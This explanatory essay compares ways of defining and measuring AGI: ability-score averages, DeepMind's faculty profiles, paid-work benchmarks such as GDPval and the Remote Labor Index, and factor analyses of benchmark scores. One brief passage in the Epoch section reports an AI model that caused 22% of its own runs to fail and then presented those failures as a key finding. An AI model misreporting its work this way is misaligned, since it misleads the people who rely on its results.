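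Because abilities work together, a system can also use a strong one to compensate for a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". Their main example is the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, which they count as working memory. A programmer who wants a model to work with a large body of code can paste all of it into the window at the start of every session. The model then seems to remember the project, but it retains nothing between sessions, and the programmer pays for it to process all the code again each time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this method fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

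Their other example is search. A model that misremembers facts can look them up, which corrects many of its errors but doesn't improve its memory. Search also can't supply what the model should have learned from its private interactions with a user.

"A Definition of AGI" compares the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. This comparison fits badly with the paper's scoring method, which adds up points and so lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. The paper notes this problem and warns that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. It therefore recommends publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total.

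### Four ways to average a profile

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a different average as the remedy. GPT-5's ten scores can illustrate its effect. As shares of full marks, they are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3.

The ten scores add up to 5.7, so their arithmetic mean is 57%. Anyone who uses this mean assumes that a point is worth the same in every field. A system could lose its whole memory and still keep the same overall score by improving in hearing and vision.

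The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It weights changes by proportion, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. GPT-5 gets 0% because one of its scores is zero, and higher scores elsewhere can't make up for that.

Both belong to a family that mathematicians call generalised means:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* controls how far strengths can make up for gaps. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, however high the other scores are.

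Fourati calculates the mean for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results to get what he calls a coherence-based measure. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% using the profile with five points for working memory and about 23% using the profile with four.

The right-hand column below shows what happens if GPT-5 gains a single point for memory storage and nothing else changes.

| Method | GPT-5's profile | With 1 point in 10 for memory storage |
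|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 37% |
| Fourati's measure | 23% | 48% |

One point out of ten for memory storage doubles the system's score on Fourati's measure. Fourati noticed a similar effect when he simulated a model with three points for storage, and took it as a sign that fixing the worst weakness matters most. That principle is reasonable, but a system with one point in ten can barely remember anything, and it is hard to believe that this would make it twice as general.

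The zero also causes a problem at negative values of *p*, where the formula would require dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. This raises the geometric mean in the table from 0 to about 15%. If he had used a hundredth instead, the geometric mean would be 39% and his own measure would be 36% for the same model. No memory test can measure the difference between a millionth of full marks and a hundredth, so more than a third of the higher figure would depend on a number chosen for convenience.

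Fourati also argues that 24% fits other evidence better than 58% does, because GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But those scores are percentages of puzzles solved, and there is no reason they should match an average over ten abilities. Later models have scored above 90% on the same puzzles, which don't test whether a model can remember information from a week earlier.

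A strict average also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 earned its six out of ten points for auditory processing by recognising speech and for its own voice, and it earned none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati combined these parts with a geometric mean, the 60% fell almost to zero. He concludes that even 24% is too high. The same method would give a tone-deaf person close to zero for hearing, however well she understood speech, and with enough subdivisions nearly everyone would score zero on some ability.

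The arithmetic mean seems too lenient for a definition that requires matching people in every ability, but the stricter means put enormous weight on small differences near zero. No single number conveys GPT-5's profile as well as the ten scores do. Fourati partly agrees, since he recommends reporting his measure beside the arithmetic mean and says no single figure can fully capture general intelligence.

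### Equal weights

Because each ability gets 10% of the AGI Score, the result depends on what counts as one ability. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, another co-author of the definition, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* sets out. Long-term storage and retrieval are one ability on that list, but Hendrycks and colleagues split them into two, so long-term memory counts for 20% of the score. If they had kept the two together and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

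McGrew's list also includes smell, touch and several abilities that involve movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they wanted to test the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. But they gave 10% of the score to speed, including 1% for controlling a pointer, which is half as much as they gave to all of history. One sample task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

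Other researchers have started from the same theory but kept different parts of it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores generality on only five areas, including the senses and movement, and gives each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It moves memory and speed to a separate measure of performance, so GPT-5's worst result would not have affected its generality score.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights are possible. They weighted the abilities equally to favour breadth, which is sensible if nobody knows which abilities matter most. The 57% score changes whenever someone changes the list of abilities, yet readers tend to treat it as progress already made towards general intelligence.

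### Levels that require most tasks

Morris and colleagues (2023) avoid averages. They rate systems on two dimensions, generality (narrow or general) and performance compared with people who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program with simple rules |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
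| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 the only general systems on the chart were chatbots, at the Emerging level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which describes the scheme, still placed the AI of about 2024 at that level. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI most closely matches most older definitions of AGI, including Legg's. They put OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most paid work two levels higher, at Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso"). Two people can therefore agree on a system's level but disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

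Whether a system qualifies under this scheme depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also have gaps and are still generally intelligent, but they decline to give a number. GPT-5's profile shows why the number matters, even though its points aren't percentiles. If the threshold is four points, GPT-5 passes on eight of the ten abilities, but raising it to five points reduces that to five abilities.

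A rule of this kind also lets a system fail some tasks completely, as long as it fails only a few. A system could be Competent on 95% of tasks and still be unable to learn anything new. Morris and colleagues call learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help prerequisites for generality, but they leave open whether a system must pass tasks that test these abilities to earn a level.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a stricter rule. A system must pass a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score for each family is its worst result on any test in that family. A system therefore can't offset poor memory with excellent reasoning, or a low score on a hard memory test with a high score on an easy one. The drawback is that a single badly designed test can hold a system back at every level.

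Morris and colleagues would let testers keep adding tasks. They didn't propose a set of tests themselves, and they don't think a fixed set would work, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do. To show that a system falls short of a level, a tester need only find things that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that a system has reached a level is much harder. Morris and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures will at some point be too unusual to matter in practice.

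### Profiles in place of a total

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 also omits a total score. In it, Burnell, Morris, Legg and colleagues criticise earlier schemes, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people.

Their eight basic faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Generation means producing speech, text or actions. Metacognition means understanding and controlling one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting habitual responses.

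The choice of list can affect how clearly a profile shows a weakness in social skills. Hendrycks and colleagues spread these skills over several abilities, with empathy under general knowledge, reading faces under vision and theory of mind under reasoning, so a system that dealt badly with people would lose a few points in each. In a DeepMind profile, the weakness would appear as one low score for social cognition, one of the two composite faculties.

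In the first of three stages of testing, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, and an outside party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write its own answers.

Testers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school. Finally, they rank the system against that sample on each faculty, which produces a profile of ten percentiles. Each percentile has a margin of error because a model can answer the same question very differently on different occasions.

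Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile across ten faculties, using invented systems as examples. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the human sample. They don't say which profile a system needs to count as an AGI.

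The framework also needs tests that didn't exist when it appeared. Good benchmarks were scarcest for five faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Many of the better benchmarks for other faculties were public, so models may have trained on them. Burnell and colleagues therefore launched a competition with the data-science site Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those five faculties. Entries closed on April 16, 2026, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on June 1.

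### Which people set the standard

"Human level" means something different in each of these schemes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult, partly to exclude the combined expertise of all educated people, which no individual has. Aguilera Briones praises this choice for its precision. But a score of 100% requires more than a good education. The sample questions include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of *contrapposto* in ancient sculpture. A test-taker must also do calculus, judge music and remember a film from last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, rather than a typical graduate. Few graduates would score 100%, and without a proper human comparison nobody knows what an ordinary graduate would score.

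DeepMind's representative sample solves that problem, but the median on every faculty is a high standard, because few people meet it. If scores follow a bell curve and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, roughly the average for human mental tests, the chance that a person is above the median on all of *n* faculties is 1/(*n* + 1). For ten faculties that is one person in 11, so a system just above the median on all ten would meet a standard that about 90% of the people in the sample would not.

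For each task, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. If 5% of adults could write computer code, a system that wrote it as well as the median coder would be at the 50th percentile by their method. Compared with all adults, it would be at about the 97th, because it would beat the 95% who can't code and half of those who can. A Competent AGI would therefore have to write code like a typical programmer, keep accounts like a typical bookkeeper and translate like a typical translator, and no single person can do all of that.

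DeepMind's sample seems the best of these for comparing a machine with people in general, because testers can measure it. A specialist is the right comparison when the question is whether a machine could replace one. Anyone who reports that a system has reached the human level should say which people were in the comparison group.

Whether a system matches human abilities also depends on the test conditions. Aguilera Briones points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether it is enough for a system to succeed when prompted. Morris and colleagues would count what a system can do under good conditions, but they show that results in ordinary use can be much worse. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but many users got worse pictures because they didn't know how to word their requests, and some bought prompts from people who did.

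### Whether a machine needs human-like parts

A machine might do everything a person can without having anything like human memory or attention. Morris and colleagues accept this, and hold that whether a system counts as AGI should depend on what it can do, not on how it does it. Burnell and colleagues take the same view of their ten faculties. They avoid separating short-term from long-term memory, because those are mechanisms of the human brain that a machine may not have. Instead, they would test how well a system keeps track of information over time.

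Hendrycks and colleagues are less consistent about this. They want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities people have, and they treat pasted text and search engines as ways of hiding that it doesn't. Yet their sample tasks check only results. A product that saved every conversation and searched the files could probably say what was on last week's grocery list, but it is unclear whether they would give it the point. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, but think testers have to consider case by case whether to allow searching in a memory test.

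If the workaround fails on long tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a long enough task will reveal the failure without anyone having to inspect the mechanism. If it never fails, it is hard to say what the system lacks. Test results therefore seem a better guide than resemblance to a brain, provided that the tests last for weeks when the ability is supposed to last for weeks, because short tests are the most likely to overlook a missing ability.

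Another reason to doubt that CHC theory supplies the right parts is that it could omit something every human mind does and machines do badly. Psychologists derived the theory from differences between people, which don't reveal an ability that everyone shares, such as colour vision in the matrix puzzles. DeepMind's list is less exposed to this problem because it also draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal abilities that all healthy people share.

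Some evidence about people's abilities may not apply to machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes four uses of CHC theory in AI testing: as a checklist, as a measure of a system's abilities, as a way to predict how the system will do elsewhere, and as a basis for decisions. A century of research on people supports its use as a checklist, but each of the other uses needs evidence from AI systems, including evidence that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. The high correlations between people's abilities don't show that a machine with a poor memory must reason badly. Fourati relies on those correlations when he argues that a gap in one ability should pull down the whole score, so his case for machines is weaker than his case for people.

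Not everyone has the full range of human abilities. A blind mathematician would score zero on visual processing, which would limit her AGI Score to 90% and make her geometric mean zero, but nobody would say she lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They leave out touch and smell for now, though both would be useful to a robot cook. Machines also have abilities that no person has, such as sensing distance with lasers, and a list of human faculties leaves these out.

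A human checklist is still useful for finding gaps, because people will expect a general system to do what people can do. GPT-5's zero for memory storage was informative even though its total score was not. Burnell and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish with data how much such gaps matter in practice. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people, but they advise testing a system on the particular job it will be used for.

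## General intelligence as the ability to do most paid work

Under the economic definition, a system is generally intelligent if it can do the work that people do for pay. Only results count, so there is no need to decide how much each gap in the system's abilities matters.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*). AI programs pass if they can "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as harder than making coffee in an unfamiliar house or earning a degree by attending university as students do.

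OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is similar to Nilsson's, which requires machines to do people's jobs, but OpenAI's also requires them to do most of the work better than people and largely without human help.

### The case for the economic definition

Paid work is easier to observe than intelligence. A client who commissions a floor plan either accepts it or sends it back, and anyone can record the outcome without a theory of the mind. Whether machines can do paid work also matters to people with no interest in such theories, because a machine that could do most jobs would affect nearly everyone's income.

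The definition also doesn't depend on how a system does the work. A bookkeeper's client only cares whether last month's invoices are in the accounts, not how the bookkeeper kept track of them.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remote Labor Index* that an AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to learn tomorrow's as well, provided it had not overfitted by learning only the particular tasks in the test. They contrast such an AI with electronic calculators, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the new jobs those people retrained for. The condition about overfitting is demanding, and it brings back Chollet's problem of telling skill from the ability to learn.

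### What the charter's words leave open

"Economically valuable work" might mean whole jobs or the separate tasks within them. A machine could do nine tenths of a nurse's tasks and still be unable to replace a nurse. It is also unclear whether the phrase includes unpaid work, such as a parent looking after a child, even though a nanny would be paid to do the same.

Whether a machine can do "most" paid work depends on what one counts. Suppose a small economy has only clerks, lawyers and cleaners, and a machine outperforms the clerks and the lawyers but not the cleaners. The machine outperforms people in two of the three occupations, but if more than half of all workers are cleaners, it does not outperform most workers.

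| Occupation | Workers | Wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | 60 | $30,000 | $1.8 million |
| Clerks | 30 | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
| Lawyers | 10 | $200,000 | $2.0 million |

The machine qualifies as AGI if work is measured by occupations (it does two of the three) or by wages (66%), but not if work is measured by the number of workers (40%).

The ranking of AI agents can depend on whether one counts the projects they complete or the dollar value of those projects. When Mazeika and colleagues had agents attempt freelance projects, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of them and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's were worth $858.

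The charter sets no threshold for "highly autonomous". Someone has to choose the task, explain it, check the result and take responsibility for mistakes, and the charter doesn't specify how much of this a person may do. Brockman and Sutskever's version of the definition, in *The OpenAI Mission*, refers only to "automated systems", which sounds less demanding. The definition in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* leaves out work and refers to AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

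### AGI in the Microsoft agreement

This vagueness had legal consequences because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built an AGI. Their 2023 contract reportedly set a threshold of $100 billion in profit, which is easy to check but a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn that much from a popular narrow product, and a company with a general system might earn far less if competitors sold similar systems cheaply.

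Willison writes that an agreement announced in October 2025 changed the clause. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, but OpenAI could no longer decide alone that AGI had arrived. An independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

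Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence that runs through 2032, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. By the time Brockman said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, the length of the licence no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached.

### GDPval

OpenAI has also tried to measure how well models do paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. The occupations have high total wages, and at least 60% of the tasks in each are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a client, using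 a price list and international health standards.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the results without being told which came from a person. (They could sometimes guess, since Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.) The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties, as Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

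GDPval's tasks don't represent all paid work, because each comes with complete instructions and the necessary files, and working out what to do is often a large part of a job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. If the tasks did represent all paid work, GPT-5.2 Pro would have met the "outperform humans at most" part of OpenAI's definition.

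Their figures also show how much autonomy matters. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. An expert then needed 109 minutes to review the result. GPT-5's work was better than the human version 39% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that in the other 61% the expert would redo the task from scratch. The expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

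That saves only 11% of the expert's time. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the same procedure took longer than the expert doing the task alone. The calculation can understate the time saved, since a dissatisfied expert might repair a draft instead of discarding it. But it also leaves out the harm caused by serious mistakes. Graders called about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insulted customers, and a win rate counts these the same as any other loss.

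Irrelevant files may hinder models less than vague instructions do. APEX-Agents, a test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, gives the model folders full of irrelevant files. The top score was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, apparently on a revised version of the test.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues took their tasks from 240 projects that people had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. They bought some of the projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork and got others elsewhere. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the median cost was $200.

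The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority says yes.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The following February, the best score was about 4%. Later in 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

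Some of the rise came from a better harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By the time of Fable 5, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Better models mattered too, since GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% under the improved conditions. Fable 5's budget of up to $150 per project was not far below the median human price, so a machine that does the work equally well may not be much cheaper.

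These results are more credible because human judges scored the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, that judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, nearly three times its score from human judges. An automated judge can miss a fake that a careful client would catch. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

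Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is for a selected set of projects, so it isn't the share of all remote work the model can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work done in teams. They also left out work that takes time to evaluate or that people can't easily judge in a web browser, which excluded most back-end programming. Their final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Leaving out most back-end programming probably lowers the score, since models are good at programming, while other exclusions probably raise it.

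### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his job over to AI agents, but they failed every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the experiment to other regular tasks at Epoch, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average.

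None of that work was good enough to use without changes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which someone who didn't know the field might have believed.

The next round, in November, tested six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average of 82%. A model can earn a partial score this high and still fail every task. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time.

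The same model can satisfy clients on 41.3% of freelance projects and never satisfy Epoch because the standards differ. A freelance project has a clear brief, and an evaluator spends about 11 minutes comparing the result with one professional's work. Epoch's tasks are more open-ended, and the graders know the work well. Epoch is a single small organisation, so its results are weak evidence about the work of accountants or architects.

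Epoch's result of "none" slightly understates what machines can do. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate it. Leaving out tasks that machines can do tends to make them score lower on the test.

### Wages, new jobs and narrow systems

The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Once machines do a job cheaply, fewer people do it and the price falls, so it makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. People move to jobs that machines do badly. If "most work" means whatever people are doing at the time, a machine could take over one occupation after another without ever qualifying. Fixing the list of jobs at some date would prevent this, but a machine could then pass by mastering an old list and, like the calculator, be unable to do new jobs when they appear. A better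 test would fix the list and add some jobs that didn't exist when the developers built the system.

Wages are also a poor measure of difficulty. Patwardhan and colleagues value a task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage for the occupation. If half of a country's radiologists retired, the rest could charge more, and reading a scan would count for more in the definition even though it was no harder.

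The time a task takes a person isn't a reliable guide to whether a model can do it, either. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on freelance projects didn't fall as the projects took people longer. A professional can transcribe some music quickly, yet a model that finishes hours of human coding work in minutes may fail at it. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks that took people under two hours, so the pattern depends on the kind of work.

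Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval's choice of occupations for a different reason. They think a test should cover the fields where the best models will have the most impact, such as chip design and biology, and they leave out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking new models, many of which cost too much to use for ordinary tasks. But it doesn't suit a definition based on most paid work, because it tests the parts of the economy where AI companies expect to have an impact instead of a sample of the whole.

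A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't require any single system to be general. The charter refers to "systems", in the plural. A thousand programs, each trained for one occupation, could together outperform people at most work even if none of them could do a second job. Requiring a single system wouldn't fully solve this, since a developer could put all thousand behind one interface, like the panel of experts in closed rooms. The combined programs could do well in an economy that already divides most work between specialists. They would fail at jobs where someone has to combine two fields, but they could still meet the definition as long as those jobs made up less than half of the total.

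### Physical work

OpenAI's definition is not limited to work done at a computer. Nilsson's employment test was clearly meant to include physical jobs too, since his lecture slides on it list housekeeping cleaners alongside financial examiners and programmers. Yet GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out physical work. Their designers say so openly, and the choice is practical for a test of software. But it is a mistake to treat a high score on either as progress towards "most economically valuable work". GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations in the wage data that Patwardhan and colleagues used, and even a perfect score would not show whether a system could do physical work such as cleaning a hotel room.

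There is a reasonable argument for leaving out physical work. A surgeon who loses the use of her hands can no longer operate but is as intelligent as before, and a model without a robot body may be in the same position. But the argument only holds for jobs where a body is all the model lacks. A cleaner in an unfamiliar room has to recognise what is rubbish and what belongs to the guest, and decide what to move first. These are mental abilities that a test made up of documents and design files doesn't measure.

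## Do AI systems have a single general factor?

AI models that do well on GDPval's office tasks usually also do well on an exam in graduate physics, even though the two tests are very different. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared AI models' scores on twelve benchmarks, four of them built around professional or practical work, and found that every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. Spearman found the same pattern, called a positive manifold, among schoolboys.

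Gignac and Szodorai define artificial general intelligence as the variance that AI systems' scores share, so under their definition this result nearly settles whether it exists. Most people want to know more than whether the scores correlate, because scores can correlate for many reasons, some of which apply to AI models and hardly at all to people.

### The factor analyses

Ilić and Gignac took their data from a public repository in March 2024. They chose twelve tests to represent four broad abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

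The four broad abilities didn't appear. The planned statistical model gave two of them negative variances, which are impossible, so Ilić and Gignac settled on a model with a general factor and one smaller factor for reading and knowledge combined.

They suggest some mundane reasons why the general factor was so strong. Models don't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions, which leaves very little measurement error to weaken the correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather similar. None covered spatial ability, memory span or speed, and two of the three reasoning tests were school mathematics. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test are also similar and correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

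Later analyses of newer models found much the same thing. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Many scores were missing, so the main analysis covers five benchmarks and the 19 models with scores on all of them. The first component, the single dimension that captures the most variance, accounted for 90% of it.

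*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) has the largest sample, with 4,395 models and 19 kinds of problem, from spotting sarcasm to evaluating logical formulas. Zhu's scores, from July 2026, are the most recent. Zhu started with 421 model configurations, but only 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks.

| Analysis | Models in main analysis | Tests | Largest factor or component | Share of what |
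|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | All variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | All variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | All variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | Variance shared between tests |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | Variance shared between tests |

The last column matters because the percentages aren't all comparable. Kearns and Zhu extracted several factors and reported the largest factor's share of the variance those factors explain together, which excludes variance specific to a single test. Zhu's first component accounts for 79.4% of all variance.

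### One factor or several

Researchers disagree about how many smaller factors accompany the main one, partly because they use different rules for counting. One rule keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single test has. A stricter rule, called parallel analysis, keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same shape. Zhu cites one analysis with three factors and another, of 60 models, with eight. Using parallel analysis, Kearns found five factors and Zhu found one.

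Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Their predictions were best when they described each model with two numbers. They could predict a model's other published scores from five well-chosen benchmarks with a median error of 3.93 points. An earlier analysis that they cite also split scores into two parts, a general level and a remainder that depended on which company made the model.

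Zhu tested whether economic benchmarks measure something separate and found that they didn't form a factor of their own. A simple average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in a held-out economic benchmark, and three factors predicted 81%. With a different family of prediction methods, which fitted worse overall, three factors had no advantage. One number therefore captures most of the differences between models on these tests, though the rest may still matter to someone choosing between two good models.

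A factor can only be as general as the tests it is computed from, so a large factor doesn't show that a system is broad. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the first component explained 95% of the variance for ten models on 23 tasks, but all the tasks were in cybersecurity.

AI systems can also have a jagged profile despite a strong general factor. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it cannot detect a weakness they all share. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories. A test on which every model gets full marks adds nothing to the analysis for the same reason.

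### How a time trend produces a factor

Suppose researchers give two tests to eight models. The four old models score 20 or 40 on each test, in every combination: (20, 20), (20, 40), (40, 20) and (40, 40). The four new models score 60 or 80 on each test, again in every combination. Among the old models, those that score high on one test are no more likely to score high on the other, so the correlation is 0. It is also 0 among the new models.

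Now pool all eight. The average on each test is 50, and the variance is 500. The covariance, which is the average product of each model's distances from the two averages, is 400. The correlation is therefore

400 / 500 = 0.8

The first component accounts for 90% of the variance in these two tests. With ten tests built the same way, it would account for 82%, more than in several of the real studies. Yet no model in the example has a general ability that makes it better than others of its generation. The scores may have risen together only because developers improved each skill separately over the same period.

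People who test children's intelligence face the same problem. Ten-year-olds beat five-year-olds at nearly everything, so a sample of mixed ages would inflate the general factor. This is one reason to compare children with others of their own age. The equivalent for AI is to remove the effect of release date and see how much of the general factor remains.

In the made-up example, subtracting each generation's average takes the correlation from 0.8 to 0. In real scores, the trend over time inflates the general factor but doesn't create all of it. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend from each benchmark, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variance in the general factor. Removing the effect of release date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the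 sample was so small that the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Parallel analysis still indicated one factor afterwards.

Zhu also warns that removing the effect of release date could remove part of the general ability that researchers are looking for. This would happen if the better data and training methods behind newer models improve all abilities at once.

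### Size, family and practice

Models released on the same day can differ enormously in size. A company's small, cheap model is usually worse at most things than its flagship, which produces correlations that adjusting for release date can't remove. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which happens to be about the average for people.

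Kearns calls the dominant factor a proxy for size and reports that it disappears in a better model, leaving two large factors with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. That model let size influence the abilities and also rescaled the scores to follow an S-shaped curve. But rescaling alone gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling broke up the factor. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to other data, the first factor's share instead rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. The exact share evidently depends heavily on how the scores are transformed.

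The factor could be real even if size explained all of it. Psychologists who explain *g* by the speed of the brain still consider *g* real. Size might be what makes a model generally able, but it can't be the only cause, since it accounts for about a quarter of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's factor and just under half in Kearns's. Among the 58 models in Zhu's data with known training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them), removing the effects of both compute and date didn't weaken the factor any more than removing the effect of date alone.

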